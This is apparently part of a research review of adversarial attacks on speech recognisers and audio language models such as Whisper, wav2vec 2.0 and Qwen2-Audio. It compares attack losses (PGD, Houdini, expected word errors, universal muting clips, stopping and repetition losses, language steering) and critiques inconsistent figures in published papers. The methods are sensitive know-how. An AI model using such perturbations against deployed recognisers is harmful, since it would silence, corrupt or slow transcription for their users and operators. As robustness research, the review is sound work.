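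The XLSR result is hard to reconcile with the wav2vec 2.0 result. Nafez and colleagues limit the perturbation's amplitude to 4.5% of each recording's root-mean-square amplitude. If the root-mean-square amplitude is a tenth of the peak, this limit corresponds to about 0.0045 in the experiment by Prescott and colleagues, who scale every recording to a peak of 1. Perturbations of similar relative size thus gave a WER of about 17% for wav2vec 2.0 and at least 102% for XLSR. The studies used different models, languages, recordings and step rules, any of which could explain the gap. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 may also have been poorly suited to that model.

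Speech language models pass an audio encoder's output to a large language model, which can transcribe speech when asked. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper-large-v3. They used 100 four-second clips to compute a single noise signal that moved the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, without using cross-entropy. They then tested the noise on 2,000 LibriSpeech clips. With an amplitude limit of 0.01, WER was 28%, against 21% for random noise of comparable size. With a limit of 0.1, which is very loud, the figures were 55% and 21%.

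WER here is measured against the model's own transcript of the clean clip, so the 21% for random noise can include changes in wording as well as misheard words. Noise ten times as strong gave the same figure, which suggests that much of it comes from wording. In one example, the model introduced the same clip with "The transcript is" in one answer and "The transcript in English is" in another. The extra words count as insertions unless the scoring removes such phrases.

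Part of the damage from the adversarial noise is clearly real. For example, "Colonel Kenton writes wisely" became "He eternal champion writes why your MP is terrible." But the signal was not fitted to each recording and its loss left out the language model, so it is a much weaker attack than PGD on Whisper. Attacking each recording's cross-entropy would probably raise the WER further.

### Comparing figures from different papers

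Decibel labels are the biggest obstacle to comparing results. In their tests on Whisper, Olivier and Raj equate an amplitude limit of 0.005 with an average SNR of 38 dB, and 0.0015 with 49 dB. Gao and colleagues equate 0.0035 with 30 dB and 0.002 with 35 dB. If perturbations shrink in proportion to the limit, Olivier and Raj's figures imply about 41 dB for 0.0035 and 46 dB for 0.002. Both values are 11 dB higher than Gao and colleagues' figures, a factor of about 3.5 in amplitude.

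Within each paper, the two figures fit the proportional rule to within 1 dB, so a slip in a single number is unlikely. Both groups used LibriSpeech, so differences in loudness probably aren't the reason either. The formulas may differ. Speech with a peak of 0.4 and a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.11 would produce both sets of labels:

20 · log₁₀(0.4 / 0.005) ≈ 38 dB, using the peak,

20 · log₁₀(0.11 / 0.0035) ≈ 30 dB, using the root-mean-square amplitude.

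Those values are plausible for recorded speech, but this explanation is a guess. *MORE* adds to the confusion because its formula derives the limit from each recording's peak, while its experiments use fixed limits of 0.002 and 0.0035.

An error of 11 dB would matter a great deal, since a change of only 5 dB moved the large model's WER by 15 points in *MORE*. If the labels for the two kinds of limit aren't equivalent, the first Whisper study's result for the large model could be weaker than *MORE*'s, even though 34.1% at 40 dB looks much stronger than 33.3% at 35 dB.

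Other researchers avoid the problem by computing a limit for each recording from its energy. Nafez and colleagues' rule guarantees an SNR of 27 dB even if every sample of the perturbation reaches its limit. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), which attacks wav2vec 2.0, limits the norm of the whole perturbation instead of each sample, so a perturbation at that limit has exactly the stated SNR. The paper also rescales its white-noise control for each recording to meet the same SNR limit.

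The number of recordings also matters, more for some models than for others. At a limit of 0.001, Prescott and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±5.2 points for Whisper's mean WER and ±0.7 for wav2vec 2.0's, each from 1,000 recordings. Whisper's interval implies a standard deviation of about 83 points between recordings. Scores between 0 and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50, so some transcripts must have scored far above 100%, and these few pull up the mean. With the same spread, a test on 75 recordings would have an interval of about ±19 points. That is too wide to rank models of similar size, but a rise from 3.4% to 87.8% would still be clear.

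Cutting each output to the reference's length, as in *MORE*, removes this problem. No score can then exceed 100%, and the 95% interval for a mean over 500 recordings is at most ±4.4 points. The 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues seems to apply its cap of 100% to the average instead. Of its 80 white-box results, 29 are exactly 100.00%. If the cap applied to each recording, each of those results would require all 500 transcripts to be entirely wrong. The uncapped averages could be 101% or 300%, so readers can't use these results to rank the attacks.

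The clean WERs in two of *MORE*'s tables are also inconsistent. Whisper-base's WERs on the two collections are 4.90% and 3.77% in the 35 dB table but are swapped in the 30 dB table, as are the large model's 3.01% and 3.36%. Clean WER doesn't depend on the perturbation level, so one table must be wrong. The 2024 paper gives 3.77% for Whisper-base on LJ-Speech, which supports the 35 dB table. The swap changes estimates of damage by at most 1.2 points.

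In the 2024 paper, SAGO and MI-FGSM have identical WERs against Whisper-base on LibriSpeech, 83.89% at 30 dB and 70.98% at 35 dB, which looks like another copying error. PGD also produces a higher WER on Whisper-tiny at 35 dB (95.3%) than at 30 dB (92.3%), although every perturbation allowed at 35 dB is also allowed at 30 dB.

Such results can vary between papers even when the model, recordings and amplitude limit are the same. For PGD on Whisper-base, with an amplitude limit of 0.002 and the first 500 LibriSpeech test recordings, Gao and colleagues reported a WER of 71.9% in 2024 and 88.7% in *MORE*. Sampling can't explain this 17-point gap, because the recordings are the same. The scoring rules probably can't either, since a cap on the average WER allows higher scores than a cap on each transcript's WER. Differences in step size or software might explain it. The gap is larger than any difference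 between optimisers in *MORE*, so only results from the same table can show which attack is stronger.

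## Losses built closer to the error rate

Cross-entropy measures only how improbable the correct transcript is, so it can't distinguish one wrong word from complete gibberish. Some attackers have therefore tried to include the error rate itself in the optimisation.

### Houdini

Cisse and colleagues built their loss, Houdini, from two factors. Let *g*(*y*) be the score that the model gives the correct transcript *y* for the altered audio, and *g*(ŷ) the score of another transcript ŷ, normally the one the model outputs. If Δ = *g*(*y*) − *g*(ŷ) is the gap between them, the loss is

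H = P(γ > Δ) · ℓ(ŷ, *y*),

where γ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and ℓ is the task loss, here the WER of ŷ. The probability is close to 0 when the correct transcript is far ahead, 1/2 at a tie, and close to 1 when ŷ is far ahead. It replaces the sudden jump in WER at a tie with a smooth curve.

The probability equals the area under the bell curve to the right of Δ. If Δ grows slightly, this area loses a thin strip of height e^(−Δ²/2)/√(2π). For a given pair of texts, ℓ is a constant, so

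∂H/∂*g*(*y*) = −(1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, *y*),

and the derivative with respect to *g*(ŷ) is the same number with a plus sign. Gradient ascent lowers the correct transcript's score and raises that of ŷ. Backpropagation then carries this gradient to the input in the usual way.

A probability can't exceed 1, so H never exceeds ℓ(ŷ, *y*). If ŷ is the model's output and decoding returns the highest-scoring transcript, Δ is zero or negative and the probability is at least 1/2. H then lies between half the WER and the full WER, so a value of 60% guarantees a WER of at least 60%. Cross-entropy gives no comparable guarantee beyond the first error.

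The trouble comes at the start of an attack. While the model still transcribes the recording correctly, ŷ and *y* are the same text, ℓ is zero, and both the loss and its gradient vanish. The attacker has to supply a wrong transcript as ŷ, and Cisse and colleagues suggest the one with the second-highest score. This makes the gradient usable but breaks the lower bound. Suppose the reference is "turn the lights off now", the candidate is "turn lights of now please", with a WER of 60%, and nothing else competes:

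| Gap Δ | Probability | Houdini | Size of gradient | WER of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.03 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 28% | 0.24 | 0% |
| −2 | 98% | 59% | 0.03 | 60% |

In the first two rows, the Houdini loss is higher than the output's WER. The bound applies to the candidate's WER, which becomes the output's WER only when the candidate scores highest.

There is a less obvious limitation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the audio is

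∇H = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, *y*) · [∇*g*(ŷ) − ∇*g*(*y*)].

Everything in front of the bracket is a single positive number, so it doesn't affect any sign. An attack that takes signed steps towards a fixed candidate therefore computes the same perturbation whether that candidate has a WER of 6% or 60%. The error rate can influence such an attack only through the choice of candidate. It would matter more for one perturbation meant to work on many recordings, because it would give the recordings different weights. If the attacker uses the model's latest wrong output as ŷ, each step also makes that output more likely instead of moving towards a worse one.

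### Houdini against the CTC loss

Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2, a CTC network with two convolutional and seven recurrent layers. They altered all 2,620 clean test recordings from LibriSpeech, once with the CTC loss and once with Houdini. The model's WER on unaltered recordings was 12%.

| Amplitude limit | WER, CTC loss | WER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
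| 0.05 | 20.0% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51.0% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Houdini's lead of 27 to 37 points is far larger than the differences between optimisers on Whisper. The model's input is a spectrogram, which lists the sound's strength at each frequency over time, so the perturbation limits are probably in spectrogram units and can't be compared with limits on audio samples.

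The error rate can hardly explain this lead, because the candidate was "Forty Two" for every recording. If a reference has at least two words and contains neither "forty" nor "two", this candidate's error rate is exactly 100%, because there are two substitutions and a deletion for every remaining word. The factor ℓ was therefore 1 for nearly the whole test set.

The remaining attack pushes away from the correct transcript and towards a fixed wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) points out that a targeted attack, which also pulls towards a chosen sentence, may severely alter the transcript even if the model never outputs that sentence. Cisse and colleagues saw this in tests where the target sounded very different from the speech. The resulting transcripts were wrong but not necessarily close to the target.

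The paper's definition of the score makes the result harder to interpret. The paper describes *g* as the total probability of all alignments that spell a transcript. "Forty Two" is so improbable for a typical sentence that its gradient would be negligible, and signed steps would go in almost the same direction as with the CTC loss. If *g* is instead the logarithm of that sum, the gradient is substantial, but the gap Δ could easily reach the hundreds on a clean recording, and in 32-bit arithmetic e^(−Δ²/2) rounds to zero once Δ passes about 14. The experiment must have involved some rescaling, or another difference between the attacks, that the paper doesn't describe.

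The character error rates also look wrong. At the smallest limit, Houdini's CER was 4.5% and its WER 46.5%. English text has between five and six characters per word, counting the space, so these rates imply about one character edit for every four words but almost one word error for every two. Only an added or missing space can cause two word errors with one edit, so nearly every edit would have to involve a space. In the published sample, most edits change letters within words. "A great saint saint Francis Xavier" becomes "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", with a WER of 100% and a CER of about 38%.

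### Listening tests and Google Voice

About 100 people took an ABX test of Houdini's audio. They heard an original recording and its altered version in either order, then one of the two again, and had to say which one was repeated. At least nine people judged each of 100 samples, and 53.73% of the answers were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't statistically significant. But with 900 independent answers, guessing would score between 46.7% and 53.3% in 95% of such tests, so listeners probably did slightly better than chance.

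The same figure appears in a comparison at a limit of 0.05, so the listening test probably covered only the smallest perturbations. It doesn't show that the ones that reached 96% WER were inaudible. A reviewer of the paper by Cisse and colleagues heard a buzzing in the submitted audio and suspected that it came from the step that turns a spectrogram back into sound. If that step left the same buzz in both the original and the perturbed audio, an ABX test wouldn't reveal it.

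That comparison was between Houdini and the probit loss, which averages the task loss over random changes to the model's weights. The probit loss used 20 altered models, which took about 20 times the computation, and gave a CER of 5.97%, compared with 4.50% for Houdini. Listeners could identify all of the probit loss's examples, apparently because the random weight changes added something like white noise.

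Cisse and colleagues tested a system whose gradients they couldn't see by playing clips to an Android phone running Google Voice. In one published example, the application made three errors in 26 words on the original clip and 17 on the altered one. In the other, errors rose from five to 21 in 25 words. These are selected examples, with no average and no comparison with perturbations made from the CTC loss. They show that the perturbations can degrade another recogniser's output, but not that Houdini's loss was responsible.

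The evidence outside speech is mixed. In human pose estimation, where a network locates a person's joints in an image, 100 attack steps with Houdini cut the share of correctly located joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while the same number with the training loss cut it to 24.12%. In image segmentation, Houdini halved the performance measure with a perturbation about 30% smaller than the training loss needed. One reviewer found the advantage clear for speech but saw no large difference in the image results.

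### Expected word errors over a list of candidates

An attack could weigh several wrong transcripts at once by maximising the expected number of word errors, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues minimised in training. Suppose beam search returns a list of candidates with log-probabilities *s*ᵢ, which the softmax function turns into probabilities *p*ᵢ that add up to 1 over the list. If candidate *i* has *W*ᵢ word errors, the expected number is W̄ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*W*ᵢ. Raising one score by a small amount raises that candidate's probability and takes from the others in proportion to theirs, which gives

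∂W̄/∂*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ · (*W*ᵢ − W̄).

An attack therefore promotes candidates that are worse than average and demotes those that are better. Take three candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and with 0, 1 and 4 word errors. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1. The next table gives the gradient for each loss, and the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the scores:

| Word errors | Probability | Gradient, expected errors | Gradient, cross-entropy | New probability, expected errors | New probability, cross-entropy |
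|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.03 | +0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.58 | +0.20 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Both losses lower the probability of the correct transcript by about the same amount. Cross-entropy moves most of that probability to the near miss, which was already the more probable of the two wrong transcripts. The expected-error gradient moves it to the badly wrong candidate, which becomes the most probable of the three. This raises the expected number of errors from 1.1 to 1.84, compared with 1.45 for cross-entropy. Unlike Houdini's gradient, this one depends on how many errors each transcript has, and using signed steps doesn't remove that dependence.

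A limited search found no attack on speech recognition that maximises this quantity. The published experience comes from training. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, for example, describes minimum word error training as a way to reduce WER below what cross-entropy achieves. Some of the difficulties found in training would probably affect an attacker too.

Shannon (2017), in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*, showed that randomly sampled transcripts can be used to approximate the gradient of expected WER, and cut WER by 5% relative to a strong baseline on Google Home queries. When Prabhavalkar and colleagues tried sampling with an encoder-decoder model, the expected number of errors fell by about half, but the WER of the beam-search output got worse. They suspect this happened because sampling includes improbable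 transcripts that beam search never considers. An attacker using samples could similarly raise the expected number of errors without changing the decoded transcript much.

Sampling also makes the gradient noisy. In the three-candidate example, four random samples miss the badly wrong transcript 41% of the time, so they give no push towards it. If the correct transcript has a probability of 99%, all four samples are correct 96% of the time. Their error counts are then equal and the estimated gradient is zero, so most of the first steps would do nothing.

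Beam search avoids this because it returns different transcripts. Training with beam search lists lowered WER by about 10.4% on held-out data, and four candidates worked about as well as longer lists. But the candidates are usually close variants of one sentence. If they all have the same number of errors, the gradient vanishes again, even when the attack could produce a much worse transcript. An attacker could add more extreme candidates, but these would have so little probability at first that they would barely affect the gradient.

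Prabhavalkar and colleagues also had to keep cross-entropy in the loss, with a weight of 0.01, to stabilise training. In an attack, the same mixture would provide a gradient when the candidate transcripts provide none.

### Search without gradients

A genetic algorithm can use the error rate directly, because it needs only a score for each perturbation. It keeps a population of perturbations, combines the best ones, adds random changes and repeats. *Did you hear that?* (2018) used this method on a model that recognises single spoken commands, to avoid differentiating its feature extraction.

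In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) extended the approach to whole sentences. They started with 100 noisy copies of each recording and scored each copy on the edit distance between its transcript and the original one, and on how much its sound features had changed. They combined pairs of good copies into three weighted averages per pair, then altered about one sample in 200 with random noise. They kept the 30 best copies for the next round and ran up to 50 rounds.

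On 100 short recordings from Common Voice, the reported WER rose from 0.5 to 5.4 for DeepSpeech and from 1.0 to 4.68 for Kaldi, an older type of recogniser. These figures are word errors per recording, not rates of 540% and 468%, since Khare and colleagues elsewhere describe the same measure as a number of words. Their calculation for the target phrases implies that the recordings were about five words long, so the true WER probably rose to around 100%.

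The perturbations were fairly strong. The altered recordings had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals. If that compares the waveforms, and the added noise is unrelated to the speech, the SNR was about 14 dB, well below the 30 to 40 dB common in attacks on Whisper. Without a test of random noise at the same strength, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the search rather than from noise alone. People who transcribed the altered clips made 1.5 word errors on average, three times as many as DeepSpeech made on the clean ones.

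Researchers at the German Aerospace Center looked for one noise pattern that works on any recording (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, 2025). Their algorithm evolves a four-second block of noise bursts and repeats it for the length of the speech. Each block's score is the character error rate (CER) it causes, summed over the training recordings, minus a penalty if the noise has more than a chosen fraction of the speech's energy. CER suits this search because it changes in smaller steps than word error rate, so the score can reflect partial progress.

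With the fraction set to 0.5, an SNR of very roughly 3 dB, the noise raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 7.1% to 50.5%. At 0.2, WER was only 11.6%. Random noise left WER close to its clean value, but Reif and colleagues drew that noise from the same distribution as the algorithm's starting population, which was sparse and limited to an amplitude of 0.02. It was probably much quieter than the evolved noise, so this comparison overstates what the search achieved.

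Neither paper reports the number of queries (transcriptions requested from the recogniser). If the method of Khare and colleagues tests about 100 perturbations per round, a full run takes about 5,000 queries for one recording. The German algorithm tests 100 noise patterns on ten recordings for 30 generations, or about 30,000 queries, but the resulting noise can then be added to any number of recordings without further queries. Using more queries did not reliably raise the WER. With 100 training recordings, or about 300,000 queries, the average WER was 45.0%, lower than with ten.

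Whisper was a much harder target. Many changes to the noise left its transcripts unaffected, so the scores gave the algorithm little to select on. The same audio could also produce different transcripts on different runs, so a pattern that scored well once might score badly the next time. This may be because Whisper's standard software retries with random sampling when a transcript looks faulty. On average, noise evolved on wav2vec 2.0, which responded to small changes, did more damage to Whisper than noise evolved on Whisper itself, so Whisper's own exact error measure was the worse guide.

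### Why attacks on Whisper mostly kept the training loss

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need before each update:

| Objective | Work per update | Can it favour a transcript with more errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | One forward and one backward pass | Not directly |
| Houdini, fixed candidate | The same, with two transcripts to score | Only through the choice of candidate |
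| Expected errors, four candidates | A beam search, then both passes with four transcripts to score | Yes, among the four |
| Genetic search, population of 100 | At least 100 full transcriptions | Yes |

Papers on cross-entropy attacks against Whisper don't explain why they use it instead of these alternatives, but speed and convenience may be the reason. Unlike teacher forcing, beam search has to generate its candidates one token at a time, which is slow when an attack succeeds because the damaged transcript may run to hundreds of tokens. Cross-entropy also provides a gradient from the first step, needs no list of candidates and comes with the training software.

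It also works so well on small models such as Whisper-tiny that a better loss could add little when scores are capped at 100%. The speech results for Houdini come from a CTC model with an unusual choice of candidate, so they give someone attacking Whisper no strong reason to switch.

An attack can combine several surrogate losses. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) combines eight to attack image classifiers, including cross-entropy, the margin by which the strongest wrong class outscores the correct one, and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automated search. The method optimises several perturbations of an image together. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any perturbation reaches, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. Smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum keep the calculation differentiable.

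On 17 classifiers trained to resist attacks, an attack using five perturbations per image fooled the model about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than a cross-entropy attack with five restarts. Most of that gain came from having several losses, not from optimising them together. Running a separate attack with each of the eight losses, and counting a success if any of them fooled the model, gave results within 0.2 points of the combined attack on every model. About 60% of the altered images scored near the maximum on all eight losses.

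These gains are much smaller than Houdini's lead in speech, but an image classifier makes only one decision per image, so its losses can't differ in how they account for the number of errors. Whisper-large would be a better test for speech. Its WER under PGD is much lower, which leaves plenty of room to test whether adding expected word errors to the loss raises it further under the same perturbation limit.

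## Losses aimed at deletions, insertions and the wrong language

Word error rate counts deletions, insertions and substitutions equally, but an attack that raises the cross-entropy of the correct transcript seems to cause mostly substitutions. The gradient raises each wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, so most of the increase goes to similar-sounding alternatives. The end token is rarely one of these in the middle of a sentence. If its probability there is one in a million, the derivative for its score is also one in a million, and the attack does almost nothing to make the decoder stop early. At the end of the sentence, the end token is correct and the attack does lower its score, but this is only one of about twenty terms in the loss.

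The published evidence for this is indirect, because Gao and colleagues report transcript lengths in *MORE* but don't split WER into substitutions, deletions and insertions. On LJ-Speech at 35 dB, PGD raised Whisper-large's WER from 3.4% to 26.5% but left the average transcript length unchanged at 18.55 tokens. In the example about the Roman type, the transcript under PGD differs from the reference by eleven substitutions and one insertion. The smaller models produce longer transcripts under PGD, so some of their errors are insertions, but other losses cause far more insertions.

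### Making the decoder stop at once

An empty transcript contains as many deletions as possible, and an encoder-decoder model produces one when its first token is the end token. Raina and colleagues looked for a 0.64-second clip that has this effect in front of any speech. If *a* is the clip and *x*ⱼ is one of the training recordings, they maximise

Σⱼ log P(*y*₁ = end | *a* ⊕ *x*ⱼ),

where ⊕ joins two pieces of audio. This sum is minus the cross-entropy of a single token, so the attack lowers an ordinary cross-entropy loss instead of raising one. In effect, it is a targeted attack whose target sentence is empty.

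Lowering the loss on one chosen token gives a guarantee that raising the loss on the correct transcript does not. If the loss on the end token falls below 0.69 for a recording, that token has more than half of the probability, so greedy decoding must choose it and the WER is exactly 100%.

Raina and colleagues trained the clip on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 2,939 others. Training on one graphics processor took about half an hour for Whisper-tiny and more than eight hours for Whisper-medium, but the finished clip works on new speech without further computation. Across eight Whisper models, it muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test recordings and cut the average transcript from about 18 words to less than one. Random clips had no effect. They trained the clip with Whisper's timestamps off and tested it with them on, when the decoder normally writes a time marker first,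 so the effect doesn't depend on that setting.

The clip failed mostly on long recordings. For Whisper-tiny, the transcripts it failed to empty had averaged 75 words without the clip, compared with 18 for the others. Even these transcripts became much shorter. Their WER, measured against each model's transcripts without the clip, was between 51% and 90%, and deletions made up at least 86% of the errors for every model. The remaining words were mostly unchanged.

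Raina and colleagues also used the size of the gradient to measure how sensitive the first token was to each part of the audio. When the attack on Whisper-tiny succeeded, the gradient size averaged 835 for the clip and 5 for the speech, so the decoder's first choice depended almost entirely on the clip. When the attack failed, the averages were 101 and 192.

A clip trained on audiobooks also worked on talks, television recordings and sentences read by volunteers, where it muted every model on at least 92% of recordings. It was less reliable when the researchers set the multilingual models to translate speech into English. The clip still muted Whisper-tiny on at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but it muted Whisper-medium on only 11% of the French recordings and 51% of the German ones. Raina and colleagues suggest that success falls as the source language gets further from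 English. Their figures don't support this for the larger models, since Whisper-small was easiest to mute in Korean and Whisper-medium was hardest to mute in French.

The clips didn't transfer between models. One made for Whisper-tiny never muted the base, small or medium model, and one made for Whisper-medium never muted the smaller ones. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no sound of its own. A word such as "zoo" sounds the same whichever model is used, so its internal representation should relate to those of other words in a similar way in every model, but the end token's representation has no such constraint.

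Their measurements only partly fit that explanation. In four of the six pairs of multilingual models, including the pair of tiny and medium, the end token's position is consistent enough by their threshold for a shared sound to exist. Training on one model could miss a shared sound that exists, but then the lack of a natural sound would not fully explain the failure. Training on several English-only models at once produced clips that muted two of them, but none that muted three.

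An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100% whether or not researchers cap the rate or truncate long outputs, so results for muting are unusually easy to interpret.

### Deleting part of the transcript

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, asked whether a quieter or shorter clip could still do damage if it didn't have to empty the transcript. They maximise the average log-probability of the end token over the first *T* positions,

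(1/*T*) Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ = end | *a* ⊕ *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The first term is the old objective, and the others make the decoder more likely to stop a little later, which would delete the rest of the sentence.

They tested both objectives on the English-only tiny and small models with 250 recordings of TED talks. With an amplitude limit of 0.005, a quarter of the one Raina and colleagues used, the original method still emptied all of the tiny model's transcripts and 98% of the small model's. At 0.0025, these shares fell to 74% and 9%.

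The main evidence for partial suppression is a WER of 97% for the tiny model at a limit of 0.00125, compared with 37.5% for a random clip. The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. Only 9% of the transcripts were empty, and their average length fell by about a tenth. BLEU, a score based on the word sequences a transcript shares with the reference, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56.

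At least one of the BLEU figures must be wrong. With a 0.4-second clip, 98% of the tiny model's transcripts were empty. Wong and Shen score an empty transcript as zero, so the average BLEU couldn't have exceeded about 0.02, but they report 0.57. Their baseline WERs with random clips are also high, at 34% to 37%, whereas Raina and colleagues measured 5.4% for the same model on a later release of the collection. Scoring capitals and punctuation as part of the words could explain the difference.

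Neither the original objective nor partial suppression consistently emptied more transcripts. For the tiny model at a limit of 0.0025, the original emptied 74% and partial suppression 43%. With 0.3-second clips at a limit of 0.005, the original emptied 38% and partial suppression 88%. Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once, and their training on the small model didn't converge under partial suppression. It is therefore unclear whether partial suppression is better.

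### Keeping the decoder from stopping

An attacker can cause insertions by making the end token less probable at the point where the transcript would finish. SlothSpeech, an attack from 2023, was by Gao and colleagues' account the only earlier one to target a speech recogniser's running time. In *MORE*, they minimise

P(*y*_L = end) − P(*y*_L = *z*),

where *L* is the last position in the output and *z* is the most probable token there apart from the end token. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.90 and "and" has 0.06. The loss is 0.84. Once the attack has brought it below zero, the decoder writes "and" and continues until the end token wins at a later position, where the attack can start again.

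The published Whisper-tiny results for this loss alone are identical to those for SlothSpeech, so Gao and colleagues apparently treat the two as the same attack. The attack doesn't use the correct transcript. On LibriSpeech at 35 dB, it lengthened Whisper-tiny's output from 22 tokens to 119 but gave a WER of only 47%, half of PGD's. But on Whisper-large its WER of 34% was about the same as PGD's, so a perturbation optimised for a single decision can also disturb the words before it.

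### Two stages instead of one sum

An attacker who wants both wrong words and a long output could add the two losses, but Gao and colleagues argue that cross-entropy would then dominate. Cross-entropy has a term for every token, while the stopping loss depends on one token at one position and usually has a smaller gradient.

The stopping loss adds to the problem because its gradient can be very small. The derivative of a probability P with respect to its own token's score is P(1 − P), which is only about 0.001 when the model gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of 99.9%. Such a small gradient would still be usable on its own, because signed steps are always full size, but in a sum it rarely changes the sign. If a sample's derivative is 0.2 for the accuracy loss and −0.01 for the stopping loss, the sample moves just as it would without the stopping loss. Weights could correct this,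 but the right weights would change during the attack. Gao and colleagues report no run with the plain sum, so how badly it would do is unknown.

MORE therefore works in two stages. It first runs 50 steps of ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, then drops that loss and minimises the stopping loss plus a repetition loss. To build the repetition loss, the software decodes the altered audio, removes the end token and writes the remaining text twice in a row. The loss is the cross-entropy of this doubled text, so lowering it makes the decoder more likely to output the text twice.

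After a fixed number of steps, the attack decodes the audio again and doubles the output to make the next target. If the output reaches the target length each time, a transcript of 35 tokens grows to 70, 140 and 280 in three rounds. Gao and colleagues double the target gradually because they expect the optimisation to be unstable if the attack starts with a very long one.

No part of the second stage checks whether the words are wrong. The transcript stays inaccurate because the text being doubled is the output of the first stage, which is already wrong. These are the results on LibriSpeech at 35 dB:

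| Attack | Whisper-tiny, WER | Whisper-tiny, tokens | Whisper-large, WER | Whisper-large, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 22 | 3.0% | 22 |
| PGD | 93.2% | 35 | 33.3% | 22 |
| SlothSpeech | 46.8% | 119 | 34.2% | 80 |
| MORE | 91.0% | 296 | 53.7% | 301 |

MORE's WER is within about two points of PGD's on the four smaller models, but 20 points higher on Whisper-large. One possible reason is that MORE's second stage steers the output towards a specific wrong text, which may work better on a resistant model than only steering it away from the right one. MORE may also have had more steps, since the paper gives the number for the first stage but not the total.

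A longer transcript also takes more computation to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate that MORE increases the arithmetic per recording 10 to 14 times, but they leave out the encoder, which processes 1,500 time steps however short the recording is. They count two operations per parameter for each token, which gives 68 billion operations for writing the transcript without the attack and 933 billion with it. If the encoder has a third of Whisper-large's parameters, the same rule gives about 1,550 billion operations for its single pass, so the attack would less than double the total. The delay grows more steeply than the total arithmetic because the decoder writes tokens one after another. They found that running time rose almost linearly with the length of the output.

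### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Gao and colleagues also tested MORE with parts removed, on LJ-Speech at 35 dB. The full attack's figures match those for Whisper-tiny. They computed WER on outputs cut to the length of the reference, so most insertions don't count. The last column below gives a lower bound on the WER of the uncut outputs. An output longer than the reference must contain at least as many insertions as it has extra words, so its WER can't be lower than the extra length divided by the reference length. The calculation assumes that the outputs and references have the same number of tokens per word.

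| Losses used | WER, output cut | Tokens | Minimum WER, output not cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean audio) | 5.3% | 19 | 0% |
| Cross-entropy | 93.6% | 31 | 65% |
| Stopping | 47.1% | 116 | 530% |
| Repetition | 7.0% | 270 | 1,360% |
| Stopping and repetition | 27.6% | 293 | 1,480% |
| Cross-entropy, then stopping | 92.4% | 121 | 550% |
| Cross-entropy, then repetition | 93.9% | 234 | 1,160% |
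| All three (MORE) | 90.9% | 297 | 1,500% |

Repetition alone gives a WER of 7.0% because of how the attack builds its target. Without the first stage, the software decodes an almost correct transcript and doubles it to form the target. The recogniser then transcribes the sentence correctly and keeps repeating it, and the scoring removes the repeats. Adding repetition to the stopping loss lowers WER from 47.1% to 27.6%, probably because a target made of mostly correct text keeps the correct words in the output.

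Cross-entropy alone is therefore among the best attacks when outputs are cut, and repetition alone is nearly useless. Without cutting, repetition alone would have a WER of at least 1,360%, while the 31-token transcripts from cross-entropy could hardly have one much above 165%, even with every word wrong. Similarly, for Whisper-large on LibriSpeech, a 301-token output for a 22-token reference has a WER of at least 1,280% before cutting and 53.7% after, whereas cutting makes little difference to PGD's 22-token outputs.

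The better scoring rule depends on who uses the transcript. In one SlothSpeech example, Whisper gets 27 of 31 words right in a sentence about medieval craftsmen and then writes "Yeah, you're not" about twenty times. A reader could ignore the repetition and keep the sentence, so the published WER of 16% describes the damage fairly well. The repetition is the main harm for live subtitles, or for a company that pays for the computing time.

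### Steering Whisper into the wrong language

A multilingual Whisper model picks a language token before it starts the transcript, unless the user has set the language. Olivier and Raj attacked this choice by using PGD to lower the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong language. They describe the language detector as essentially a classifier trained with cross-entropy, so the attack has to change only one decision. The loss doesn't involve any words of the transcript, but every later token depends on the language token.

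The attack needed only 30 steps, compared with 200 for their attack on the transcript, and an SNR of 45 dB, where the speech has about 178 times the amplitude of the perturbation. Olivier and Raj tested Whisper-medium on 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages, and steered it towards English, Tagalog or Serbian. They give the results in words as ranges:

| Language spoken | Effect of the attack |
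|---|---|
| Armenian, Lithuanian | WER above 100% |
| Czech, Danish, Indonesian | WER of 75% or higher in the worst cases |
| Italian, English | WER 16 to 60 points higher |

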